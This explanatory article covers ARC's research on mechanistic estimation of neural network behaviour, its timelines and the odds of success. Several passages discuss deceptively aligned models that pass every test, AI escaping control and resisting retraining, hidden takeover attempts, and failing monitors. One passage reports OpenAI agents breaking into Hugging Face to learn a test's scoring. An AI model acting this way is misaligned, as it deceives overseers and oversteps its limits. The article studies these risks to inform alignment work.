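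The estimator must then calculate the cumulants of the sum from the tables. Each cumulant is a sum of terms, each a product of entries from several copies of the tables. If the function has only a degree-2 table, A, the third cumulant is 8 times the sum of A_ij × A_jk × A_ki over all i, j and k. With higher degrees, the copies can connect in infinitely many patterns.

If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, the computing budget is large enough to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise, the estimator needs a fast way to add up each pattern and to recognise patterns too small to matter. ARC was still looking for such a method in November 2025. It also warned that the finished algorithm might be so complicated that it would run slower than sampling.

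This is ARC's most developed example of what advice might contain, but it avoids much of what makes trained networks difficult. Training here only sets the weight given to each random hidden neuron, while in an ordinary network it also changes what the hidden neurons respond to, through many layers.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC has also worked on tiny networks in which training changed every weight. Its *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of simple task. It came out soon after Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Anthropic's team has also moved away from that goal, towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). ARC argued that researchers had put too little effort into fully understanding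 slightly complex networks.

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each network reads the numbers one at a time and updates a few hidden neurons after each. It then scores every position and picks the one with the highest score.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
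| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete, and about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no competitive estimate of the accuracy |

The 10-parameter network has to find the second-largest number in a list of two, which is the smaller one. ARC wrote an ideal version of this network by hand. After it reads both numbers, x₀ and x₁, one hidden neuron holds x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and zero otherwise. The other neuron does the same for x₀ − x₁. The score for x₀'s position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for x₁'s position is the second minus the first, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

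The trained network does nearly the same thing, but in some cases it weights the two numbers slightly unequally, by about one part in 2,048, so it gives a wrong answer only when the numbers are almost equal. If each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, the wrong answers fill two thin wedges beside the diagonal. They cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. ARC got this figure with a handful of calculations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

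ARC also applied surprise accounting. It checked the signs and rough sizes of the weights (14 bits), made four comparisons (4 bits), and found two near-equalities that were each about a 1-in-2,048 coincidence (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the network. It thought 40 bits plausibly met that standard.

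This analysis covered every region of the plane in which the network acts as a linear function. The number of regions grows exponentially as the list gets longer. For the 32-parameter network, ARC kept the work manageable by using approximate symmetries to check several regions at once. This wasn't enough for the 432-parameter network, so the researchers looked for recognisable parts instead.

ARC found that five of the network's 16 neurons approximately keep track of maximums. One holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Others hold the largest number so far outside one particular position, minus the latest number. These maximums help with the task because leaving out a position can reveal both the largest and second-largest numbers. In the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the second position lowers the maximum from 9 to 5, while leaving out either of the others doesn't change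 it. The drop shows that the largest number is in the second position, and the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it has 22 hidden neurons, compared with 16 in the trained network.

Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade network, and its approximations got worse for the more complicated neurons. As a result, it had no adequate mechanistic estimate of the 95.3% accuracy. Sampling a thousand runs of this network takes about 2.9 million multiplications and typically estimates its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. To compete with sampling, a mechanistic method would have to do as well with about the same amount of arithmetic.

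In an August 2026 comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us", and that ARC couldn't yet succeed even for the simplest networks. This is consistent with the first row of the table because ARC regards its analyses by hand as a warm-up, and wants an algorithm that can produce such explanations for networks of any size. Matolcsi, who worked on some of these models, wrote in 2025 that he would be extremely impressed and surprised by a method that explained several networks doing different tasks.

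### Attempts to solve the challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. An estimate for a single network might be close by luck, so ARC suggested testing each method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. Testing on networks trained from different random starting points would be better but would take more compute.

Keane posted one of the most detailed attempts in reply. Keane observed that once a large number arrives, each neuron's on-off pattern over the following steps is fairly stable. If the pattern is known, every step is linear, and the steps can be combined into one operation. Keane found a different combined operation for each of the 90 possible pairs of positions of the largest and second-largest numbers. Two or three directions account for most of the variation in the scores.

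This analysis describes how the network finds the right answer but doesn't estimate how often. Keane simplified the problem by setting every number except the largest two to zero, and the network is then right every time. Its 4.7% error rate on the full problem must therefore depend on the other eight numbers. Someone replied asking Keane to use the analysis to estimate the accuracy, and to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

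A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claimed to have solved the network completely with a tool called ATLAS. According to the AI-written summary in the comment, the network makes mistakes only when two numbers next to each other in the ranking are too close in value. Adding up these cases gives an accuracy of 0.953019, exactly the figure from sampling. The summary also gives an error rate of 1 in 12,915 for the 10-parameter network, which agrees with ARC's figure.

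The exact match for the larger network is suspicious. An estimate from a million random runs is typically off by about 0.0002, so a calculation that didn't use those runs would almost never agree with it to six decimal places. Such close agreement would be likely only with roughly 200 billion runs. The tool may instead have sorted the same sampled inputs into categories and counted them, which ARC wouldn't consider mechanistic. The summary doesn't compare error with the amount of computation used, and the code is private, so the claim doesn't yet meet ARC's challenge.

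### Advice as compression

The tables for the two-layer network work only for that kind of network, and ARC has no general format for advice. Mike Winer wrote for ARC in June 2026 that its best guess for such a format was some type of compression.

If only one network in a million has some strange property, a network with that property can be identified by its place in a list of all such networks. This takes about 20 fewer bits than identifying it among all possible networks, not counting the few bits needed to state the property. A sufficiently strange property therefore always makes a network more compressible. But rebuilding the network from its place in the list means testing every possible network, which would take far too long, and useful advice has to be fast to unpack as well as short. Winer reported that some measure of compressibility under a time limit seems to be involved when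 mechanistic estimators fail.

The length of the shortest description isn't a good measure of structure. A random string of digits can't be compressed, yet the words "it's random" describe everything important about it. Winer therefore suggested using sophistication, which is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member.

For example, a million weights might form a 1,000-by-1,000 table that is the product of two much thinner tables, containing 20,000 numbers in total, plus a little random noise. The 20,000 numbers are the structure, and the noise could have been different without changing anything important. If π contained the 20,000 numbers, the estimator could treat the rest as it treats a random network. Compression appeals to ARC because it would turn any trained network into a typical draw from some known distribution.

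The simplest version could fail on a network that scrambles its own weights, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case. Winer wrote that good examples on simple models would be a huge win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Such an example might come from AlgZoo.

### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Networks trained on real data also contain facts that nobody could derive from the rest of the network, which ARC calls empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man with that name became president, and that reason lies outside the network.

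Matolcsi called this his biggest fear about finding explanations. In his experience, ARC's researchers often put off their hardest questions until they could solve this one, and he came to think this was where the project was likely to fail. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended Matolcsi's posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to ARC's vision.

An explanation has to include some facts without explaining them. But if one of those facts can be that "Obama" follows "Barack", another might be that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to. The second fact would hold in every test, even for a deceptively aligned model. Matolcsi saw no clear place to draw the line between these two kinds of fact.

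At the time, ARC planned to avoid drawing a line. The search for an explanation would have a computing budget equal to some percentage of the compute used in training, and a scoring rule would reward explaining the most important things first. ARC hoped the search would explain everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out. For this to work, the scoring rule had to treat "Obama follows Barack" as a starting assumption. It also had to reward breaking down "the model behaves nicely in tests" into "the model wants power" and "pretending to be nice helps it get power", if that was the real reason. Matolcsi thought ARC had no good plan for designing such a rule, and doubted that one could exist.

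His example was a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But if the scoring rule rewards such explanations, the search might use its computing budget to rediscover Newton's laws, which the model never learned. Searching for things the model never learned could take far more computing than training did, and the budget might run out before the search found anything dangerous.

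Matolcsi considered several ways to keep the search on track:

- **Explain only the model's thinking, and leave out its picture of the world.** The two are probably hard to separate. Some facts about the world also matter for safety, such as how likely a model thinks it is to see its signal to start a coup. The model's thinking may also be full of quirks that the model can't explain, as human psychology is.
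- **Explain only what the model itself understands.** Matolcsi worried that this treats the model too much like a person. He couldn't see what it would mean for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number.
- **Start from the catastrophe and work backwards.** The search would look for the reasons why a trusted but slow catastrophe detector rarely raises an alarm. This gives it a definite target, but ARC had no method for tracing an alarm back through the detector to the relevant parts of the model.

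The search is also harder because language models spend much of their training learning to predict the next word in ordinary text, long before anyone trains them for a specific task such as guarding a vault. The search would therefore have to find an explanation of the model's success at prediction that could later explain any more specific behaviour.

A defender of ARC's plan replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. By lowering the loss, gradient descent determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from a theory, without anyone specifying this. A good enough scoring rule for explanations might work in the same way. One response was that training only has to improve performance, whereas an explanation has to reveal scheming even when the scheming doesn't affect performance, without wasting effort on the countless other things that don't affect it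 either.

### Explanations that appeal to goals

People often explain events by someone's goals. Matolcsi doesn't know how food gets onto a shop's shelves, but he expects to find it there because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. He expected that any short explanation of events in a world full of people and AI systems would have to include steps like this.

But for the diamond in the vault, such an explanation could be useless. "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains the footage equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do part of the work. Matolcsi never learned how much ARC would allow an explanation to depend on goals. He expected ARC to answer that an explanation needs to include only what the AI itself knows, but he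 couldn't turn that into a definite rule.

A similar difficulty arises when a model uses a search engine or runs code, because its success then depends partly on what is on the internet and whether the code interpreter works. The explanation can't contain the whole internet. But Matolcsi argued that if it contains only what the model believes about the internet, it seems to explain why the model expects to succeed instead of why it succeeds.

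### Christiano's reply

In 2025, an ARC researcher at first hoped to avoid empirical regularities by studying networks and inputs with exact mathematical definitions. After more thought, the researcher accepted that no realistic use in alignment could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

Christiano answered Matolcsi in more detail after returning to ARC in 2026. He said ARC had previously been willing to treat even some facts about computations as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. He agreed that this was frightening, because ARC could treat "the model tells the truth" the same way. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC wants to derive that figure from the two programs and the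 rules, more accurately than by playing out a comparable number of games.

ARC no longer needs the advice π to select the important questions, because π describes all the structure the model has learned. The advice leaves out details without structure, which the estimator works out with its own computing budget when a question depends on them. A very specific question may need a little extra advice.

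ARC then allows brute facts only about data from an unknown source, and prefers the simplest facts that suffice. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so naming the two in "Obama follows Barack" takes about 31 bits. By contrast, the claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. For it to be a fact about the data, the process that produced the data would have had to check the model and discard every case in which it misbehaved. Christiano argued that no sensible learning system would adopt such a hypothesis. He wants a long list of simple facts from which the model's performance follows.

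He gave a similar answer for calculators and other tools. The explanation would include facts about the environment, for example that typing an expression into a calculator gives an accurate result. An algorithm would learn these facts by predicting the quantities that the rest of the explanation needs.

In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also explained how ARC hopes to do without any statement about a model's goals or what it is "trying" to do. The estimator should give a chess program a lower chance of winning a particular game if the program will play badly on purpose, because trying is part of how it wins games. Similarly, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model begins a takeover attempt. This fails if the model can hide the takeover even from investigators, and Christiano acknowledged that ARC would then need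 to solve the harder problem of referring to the real events behind the evidence.

Christiano conceded Matolcsi's point about an AI that builds another AI. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned system will be able to align its successors, but he expects ARC to help automated researchers with that problem as it helps human researchers.

### What the reply leaves open

Under this reply, no fact about a computation can count as a brute fact, including facts like the queen's value. The reply also makes ARC's claim easier to test. The inputs to the AlgZoo networks come from a known normal distribution, so if ARC can't explain these networks, it can't attribute the failure to empirical regularities. But the new aim is more ambitious. Christiano accepted this and said that it moved the difficulty to the earlier steps of the plan.

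Part of Matolcsi's problem remains in choosing which facts about the data to learn. Christiano wants to learn roughly the same facts as the model does, and expects that learning whatever is needed to predict the loss would cover at least those. But the search could also go beyond them. A preference for simple facts favours one law of gravity over separate facts about apples and the Moon, so the search might still look for a theory the model never found. A limited computing budget would stop the search eventually, but wouldn't ensure that it used its computation well.

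Explaining a model also requires separating learning about the data from testing the model. Winer argues that the two should be treated differently because training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nature hasn't been optimised to do either. ARC can therefore use samples to learn about the world, but not to judge the model.

Winer's simplest example is a single number x drawn from a bell curve with a known width but an unknown average. An estimator can estimate the average from its samples, then calculate the model's behaviour on the whole curve. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 1 and a true average of 0, and the model fails whenever x is above 3, which happens about once in 740 draws. Estimating the average first gives a squared error about 69 times smaller than counting failures in the same samples.

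The improvement depends on the data following a bell curve. If very large values are more common than a bell curve predicts, the estimate will be too low, and a modest number of samples may not reveal the mistake. In real use, a learned model of the data would replace the bell curve, and the estimate of a rare failure would depend on how well that model describes situations that rarely appear in the samples. Christiano accepts that these learned hypotheses about the world need to generalise well. The argument that natural data aren't designed to mislead is weaker when the data include text written by other AI systems.

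One possible solution is to use a generative AI model to produce the inputs, which would turn the whole question into a computation. But that model would have to learn from real data, so ARC would need to explain it too. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC had spent very little time on real data, though the problem had recently become a series of definite technical questions. Christiano thinks ARC can safely leave these questions until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and could then test its answers fairly quickly.

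## Why its researchers make the bet while expecting powerful AI soon

ARC can't yet explain a network with 432 weights, and its vice-president of research expects AI to prove theorems better than people before 2030. Christiano's deadline for the project is the arrival of broadly superhuman AI, which will be better than people at nearly all work, including alignment research, and so will make ARC's own labour obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he nevertheless called the next few years at ARC an exceptional opportunity. He gave numbers for the main steps of his argument, so readers can work out which steps the conclusion depends on.

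### How soon they expect it

In autumn 2023, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures nearly all of a star's energy. Christiano gave it a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He had come up with these figures at least six months earlier and called them made up. The assumptions he gave in the interview implied about 60% by 2040. He thought AI would need to be doing human jobs by about 2027 to meet the 2030 date.

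His 2026 announcement gives no dates, but it treats the deadline as a matter of years. Hilton was more specific in *The future of human mathematics* (2026). About a year earlier, he had written that superhuman mathematical AI would plausibly arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He now thought this forecast was, if anything, too slow, and he expected AI to be superhuman at purely formal problems, such as proving theorems, before the end of the decade.

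Forecasters outside ARC also shortened their timelines in 2026. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, recounts that experts' timelines were already shortening again when its host published a video about why they had lengthened. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress.

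These milestones would probably come before Christiano's deadline, but perhaps not long before it. If AI can do all of AI research, AI that is better than people at nearly everything could soon follow.

### Methods that may stop working

Christiano argues that today's models aren't aligned with what people want, and that penalising bad behaviour in training may not fix this, because a model may learn to avoid the penalty instead of learning to behave well. A powerful model of this kind might escape human control to cheat without being penalised. It would also have a reason to stop its developers from regaining control, because they would then retrain it. A deceptively aligned model would be more dangerous still, and because it would do well on every test, training would reinforce its goal.

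Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three groups: studying how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations, building monitors and controls to prevent a takeover, and trying to detect misalignment. He puts the chance at 20–30% that, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, developers will no longer be able to use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

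He worries that the methods would fail together. Capable models may pursue whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details, and then none of the first group's methods will work. Monitoring will fail once people can't recognise a malicious act even when another AI points it out. Better detection would then mostly provide evidence of a problem that nobody could fix. In that case, adding researchers to any of the three groups would mainly gain time.

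ARC's training objective would include an estimate of how the model will behave in situations that never come up in training, so Christiano thinks the method would probably work even if every capable model learned to pretend to be aligned during training. He therefore calls ARC the most promising single backup plan. He also considers ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks a backup plan, but thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed.

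One commenter on the announcement thought the 20–30% figure made no sense, because current methods already fail on current models. The commenter argued that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, in environments loosely associated with being good. Companies invest very different amounts in alignment techniques, but in the commenter's view the latest security incidents occurred at about the same rate in all their models. The commenter also said that supervision was so poor that developers took weeks to notice their models hacking other companies.

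Christiano replied that existing models still won't take over, though it isn't clear how long the remaining defences will last. He also thinks developers could push existing methods much harder. He and the commenter disagree about how far those methods can go, and nobody can settle that from today's failures alone. If the commenter is right, the true figure is far above 30%. A backup plan would then be more valuable, but the breakdown would probably also come earlier, leaving ARC less time to prepare one.

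### What a delay would buy

If existing methods fail, governments and companies could slow AI development while researchers look for alternatives. Christiano expects such a slowdown to give them months or years. He thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of severe risk.

Christiano sees reason for people to start now, even though AI systems could do much of the research during a delay, because he doubts that AI would remove the human bottleneck in time. AI's strategic and conceptual work may still be "slop" that looks good in the short term. Even very competent systems would struggle to divide a long project into parts that many copies could work on in parallel. People would also have to understand an unfamiliar solution quickly enough to trust it, while immediate threats took up most of their attention.

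Two outside forecasts partly support this. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that automation will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. The Redwood Research forecast predicts that AI will do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. ARC's unfinished work includes deciding what "mechanistic" means, and a computer can't check a definition the way it checks a proof.

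But the argument assumes that AI will be bad at this kind of thinking until very late. AI systems have improved faster at mathematics than Hilton expected, and a mathematical agenda might be one of the first kinds of safety research they can take over. If so, ARC's current work would only bring forward results that AI would soon have found.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can be useful if powerful AI arrives soon, because people can direct AI researchers to continue it. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. On this view, ARC's work can be useful even if ARC doesn't finish it before powerful AI arrives. A commenter objected that a flawed agenda might entrench bad ideas, and that researchers who have invested in long projects have a motive to believe this argument.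 Both objections apply to ARC. It has already abandoned several of its ideas, including most of the approaches in its report on eliciting latent knowledge, and an AI that had started from those would have wasted its effort.

### Thinking done in advance

Preparing now also makes sense only if researchers can predict roughly what kind of AI they will have to align. As evidence that they can, Christiano cites an essay he wrote in 2016, before transformers existed, about what he called prosaic AI alignment. In it he suggested that a large neural network, combined with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention and trained by reinforcement learning, could plausibly reach human-level thinking. He regards this as a good description of AI in 2026, and suspects that the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will be smaller than those of the past ten years.

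Christiano wouldn't bet on researchers learning much about how to design a replacement by waiting to see how existing methods fail. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Christiano argues that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that does this and one that tries to take over the US government, which would be a smarter model doing a similar thing.

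The 2016 essay is a good sign that he can foresee the broad shape of AI, but ARC's method depends on finer details. Commenters asked whether it would extend to models that keep learning after release, and to many agents that interact over long periods. If a model keeps learning, ARC's explanation of it would have to keep changing too. ARC hopes to update the explanation after each small step of training, so the difficulty may just be the amount of computation required. Extending the method to many agents is harder, since a group can do things that no single network in it would do.

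Christiano also said that his 2016 essay put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding. He now thinks understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort going to the most promising new methods. His argument for ARC is therefore compatible with most researchers doing something else. He told Patel in 2023 that more people should work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do, than on ARC's project, though he considered ARC "quite a good bet overall".

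### One chance in ten

Christiano puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before the deadline at about 10%. The goals he lists are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to get accurate estimates from the explanations, including for questions that sampling can't feasibly settle.

A 10% chance of achieving all three goals requires an average chance of about 46% for each, given that the earlier ones succeed. Christiano gives less than even odds that explanations can be found. If the first goal has a 40% chance, the other two need about 50% each. These odds are generous for steps that ARC has barely begun, and they have to include the risk of running out of time.

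Earlier estimates from people at ARC weren't very different:

| Period | Whose estimate | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Christiano | 25–50% | Finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of failure |
| 2023 | Christiano | 10–20% | Explanations that work for every use ARC had in mind |
| 2023–2025 | ARC staff, as Matolcsi understood them | 10–20% | ARC's ambitious plans |
| 2025 | Matolcsi | About 0% | ARC's ambitious plans |
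| 2026 | Christiano | About 10% | ARC's most ambitious goals, before broadly superhuman AI |

The 2021 figure concerns a broader aim, so it isn't directly comparable to the later ones. The 2023 and 2026 figures are close, although three years passed between them, in which ARC gave up its search for a single estimator and mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection. Progress on random networks may have made up for the lost time. It may also be that people tend to give a number like 10% for ambitious projects they believe in, and don't revise it much in response to evidence.

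Christiano told Patel that if the project failed, the most likely reason would be that what ARC wanted from an explanation was incoherent or intractable. Hilton recommended ARC and several other theoretical groups in an essay for mathematicians, but added, "I don't think any of us have exactly the right ideas yet". He mainly hoped that a newcomer would notice something crucial they were all missing.

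Matolcsi, who left because he had become so sceptical, compared ARC to a team building a bridge across the Atlantic. The people studying tiny networks were laying bricks in Liverpool, while those discussing how to use explanations that nobody had yet were planning the road in New York. He admitted that putting the chance of success at about zero might sound overconfident. But if he raised his estimate only for that reason, he wrote, the stakes were so high that he would "Pascal-mug" himself into working at ARC. He was referring to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to justify almost any sacrifice.

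### What the numbers imply

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

If the whole benefit came from the 10% chance of full success, success would have to earn ARC credit for removing a fifth of the risk, because 10% of a fifth is 2%. That fifth is the share of the risk a working method would remove, multiplied by ARC's share of the credit, since someone else might have developed the method anyway. For example, the method might halve the risk and ARC might deserve 40% of the credit, or it might remove a quarter of the risk and ARC might deserve 80%.

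Christiano also counts smaller paths to impact, which reduce the fifth somewhat. Hilton described one in a 2025 reply to Matolcsi. He said the best case for ARC was an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He thought this would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network would be. Matolcsi saw a decent chance that ARC's work would produce some neat practical technique by accident. He considered research done in this hope somewhat useful but not the best way to make AI safer, and believed that people at ARC would agree.

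Keeping the fifth fixed shows how the benefit depends on ARC's chance of success:

| Chance of success in time | Cut in takeover risk | Risk after the cut, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 19.6% |
| 5% | 1% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 19.96% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 19.996% |

At a 1% chance, ARC would still reduce a risk to everyone alive by 0.04 percentage points, which is a lot for such a small organisation. Matolcsi wanted to resist the pull of those stakes, but he didn't need to round the chance down to zero to do so. The stakes are equally high for every other project that could reduce the same risk, so a researcher only has to ask whether ARC reduces it more than the alternatives do.

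The fifth could also be too high, because ARC's plan doesn't extend to AI that an aligned AI builds. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out Christiano's April 2023 estimates, which gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15% from AI that people build and 7% from smarter AI that the first systems later build. If the same split applies now, success would directly address only about two-thirds of the risk.

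Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubted that explaining a network could show whether it is aligned. In the commenter's view, whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on what the person wanted, who else it affects and what happens afterwards, and a model's weights don't contain those facts. Christiano answered a similar question by saying that ARC was currently working on questions about computations, which have precise meanings. He had some thoughts about how to refer to things such as the diamond behind the camera footage, but called them "far from a complete story".

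### If the deadline comes sooner

The 10% chance averages over different dates for the deadline. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay about planning for a wide range of dates, gave a 25% chance that AI fully automates its own research in under two and a half years, and a 50% chance in under five. Suppose ARC's chance of success is 2% in the shortest case, 8% in the middle one and 15% in the longest. These three rates are only illustrative, but with the commenter's dates they add up to Christiano's 10%:

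| Time until AI automates AI research | Chance of this case | ARC's chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2.5 years | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2.5 to 5 years | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Over 5 years | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |

Three-quarters of ARC's chance comes from the longest case. Swapping the probabilities of the shortest and longest cases lowers that chance to about 6.8%, and ARC's work then lowers a 20% risk to about 19.73%. If the shortest case were certain, the risk would fall only to 19.92%. ARC's work is therefore a bet against short timelines, even though its researchers take them seriously. They only have to think that long timelines, even if unlikely, are probable enough to be worth preparing for.

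A delay would help ARC by moving some short-timeline cases into the middle row. A two-year delay after existing methods stopped working could be worth more to ARC than to researchers who depended on those methods. ARC therefore benefits from policies that make a delay possible.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each timeline by its probability and by how much a given strategy could achieve in it. If AI comes soon, fewer other solutions will be ready, so a working method would matter more. But ARC would be much less likely to produce one. In the example above, its chance is more than seven times lower in the shortest case than in the longest. *Broad Timelines* argues that people working on the arrival of advanced AI are already hedging strongly against an early date. If so, an extra person might do more good by preparing for a later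 one.

ARC's research could also make powerful AI arrive sooner. A commenter warned that if researchers found greatly compressed explanations of how AI systems perform difficult mental tasks, developers could probably build systems that perform them much more efficiently. ARC expects an explanation to be as long as the network it explains, which would make the risk smaller. But its best current guess is that advice is some kind of compression, so it can't dismiss the worry.

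### Poor use of good methods

Christiano himself made one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, and that an AI takeover happens anyway because developers don't apply them well enough. When a reader asked how this fit with an overall takeover risk of roughly 20–30%, Christiano replied that he only meant that the 70–80% of cases in which the methods could work are no "cakewalk". Some of the other cases could also turn out well if researchers find new methods or countries agree not to build uncontrollable AI. He wrote that the cases in which existing methods could work are dangerous enough that technical people should by default try to reduce that danger.

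ARC's value depends heavily on the balance between the two kinds of danger. Suppose the total risk is 20%, existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and ARC's method helps only after a breakdown, when it halves the danger.

- If a breakdown leads to a takeover 60% of the time, these cases account for 15 of the 20 percentage points. Success would remove 7.5 points, or 37.5% of the total risk. Christiano's figure would then be right if ARC deserved a little over half the credit.
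- If a breakdown leads to a takeover 30% of the time, these cases account for only 7.5 points, and poor use of workable methods accounts for the other 12.5. Success would remove 3.75 points, or about 19% of the risk. Even with all the credit, ARC would fall just short of Christiano's figure without its smaller paths to impact.

ARC's method might also help where existing methods could work, for instance by showing that a monitor has missed something. But better tools won't make companies more careful. If developers let agents run for weeks without noticing that the agents are hacking other companies, they may not use a new estimator that makes training more expensive.

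### The same people on other work

Christiano still works one day a week for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he could spend all his time advising governments and AI developers. He gave that up, at least for now, because he thinks the safety community undervalues work like ARC's.

ARC has five full-time researchers, so reducing the risk by 0.4 percentage points comes to 0.08 points each. If poor use of workable methods accounts for 12.5 points of the risk, about 156 equally productive near-term researchers would eliminate that part. A field of several hundred people must average less than 0.08 points per person, and someone who joins a crowded field usually adds less than the average. By Christiano's figures, ARC is a far better use of a suitable researcher's time than ordinary safety work.

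The size of this advantage is also a reason to doubt the figures. Anyone who compares many projects and joins the one that looks best has probably overrated it. Christiano wrote that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would pay off and the risk would be greatly reduced. Fifty such projects, each cutting the remaining risk by 2%, would lower the risk from 20% to about 7%. If ARC's real chance is 1%, its researchers contribute 0.008 percentage points each, and near-term work could plausibly compete.

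The comparison also depends on who the researchers are. Mathematicians can work on cumulants but may have little to offer on monitoring models at an AI company. Hilton addressed his essay to them for this reason, and urged them to make the most of the last few years in which their work has practical as well as aesthetic value. Their alternative may be mathematics that AI will soon do better, so they give up less by joining ARC than an experienced safety engineer, who could improve monitoring but would have little to offer on cumulants.

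ARC expects to grow rapidly, which makes its value per person less certain. If it grew to 20 researchers without improving its odds, each would account for 0.02 points instead of 0.08. Hiring more people would be worthwhile only if they made success more likely or brought it about sooner, and solving ARC's hardest problems may depend more on a new idea than on additional researchers.

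## How long the work may take and what would show it has failed

ARC has a deadline, and its record gives some idea of how quickly it gets results. The table shows ARC's aims at each stage, the results, and what it gave up or put off.

| Period | Aim | Result | Dropped or put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A way to train a model to report what it knows, with no known case in which it fails | A counterexample to every strategy ARC had thought of | Most of those strategies, within a few years |
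| 2022 | One estimator for heuristic arguments from all of mathematics | Six properties a good estimator should have, and no estimator with all six | The general language for arguments |
| 2023 | Explanations that reveal when good behaviour has an unusual cause | No precise statement of the problem | Mechanistic anomaly detection, mostly on hold by 2026 |
| 2024 | Rules for a good estimator, and estimates of rare outputs in small language models | No satisfactory rules; importance sampling beat the method drawn from ARC's theory | The search for perfect rules |
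| 2025 | Estimates that match sampling for the same computing cost | A conjecture that researchers can test case by case, and methods for a few random problems | Experiments on language models |
| January 2026 | Full accounts of tiny trained networks | Accounts by hand of networks with 10 and 32 parameters; a partial one for 432 | – |
| May 2026 | Estimates that beat sampling on random networks | Success on wide, shallow networks; sampling ahead on deep ones | – |
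| Since August 2026 | Automatic explanations of trained networks | Nothing on ARC's blog by mid-November | Real-world data, and a definition of good behaviour |

ARC did not achieve any of its pre-2025 aims as originally stated. Its later aims are smaller and much easier to check. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a visitor's trouble turning eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) into experiments on existing models, but calls the problems ARC was working on in late 2025 "astonishingly concrete".

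This record could come from a group that replaces each goal it misses with an easier one, or from a group that is learning which question to ask. ARC's newest aim supports the second explanation because it isn't easy. In 2025 ARC would have let an explanation take some facts about a computation as given, and now it wants to explain them all. But ARC's only firm successes are on random problems and on two tiny trained networks that people analysed by hand, which supports the first explanation.

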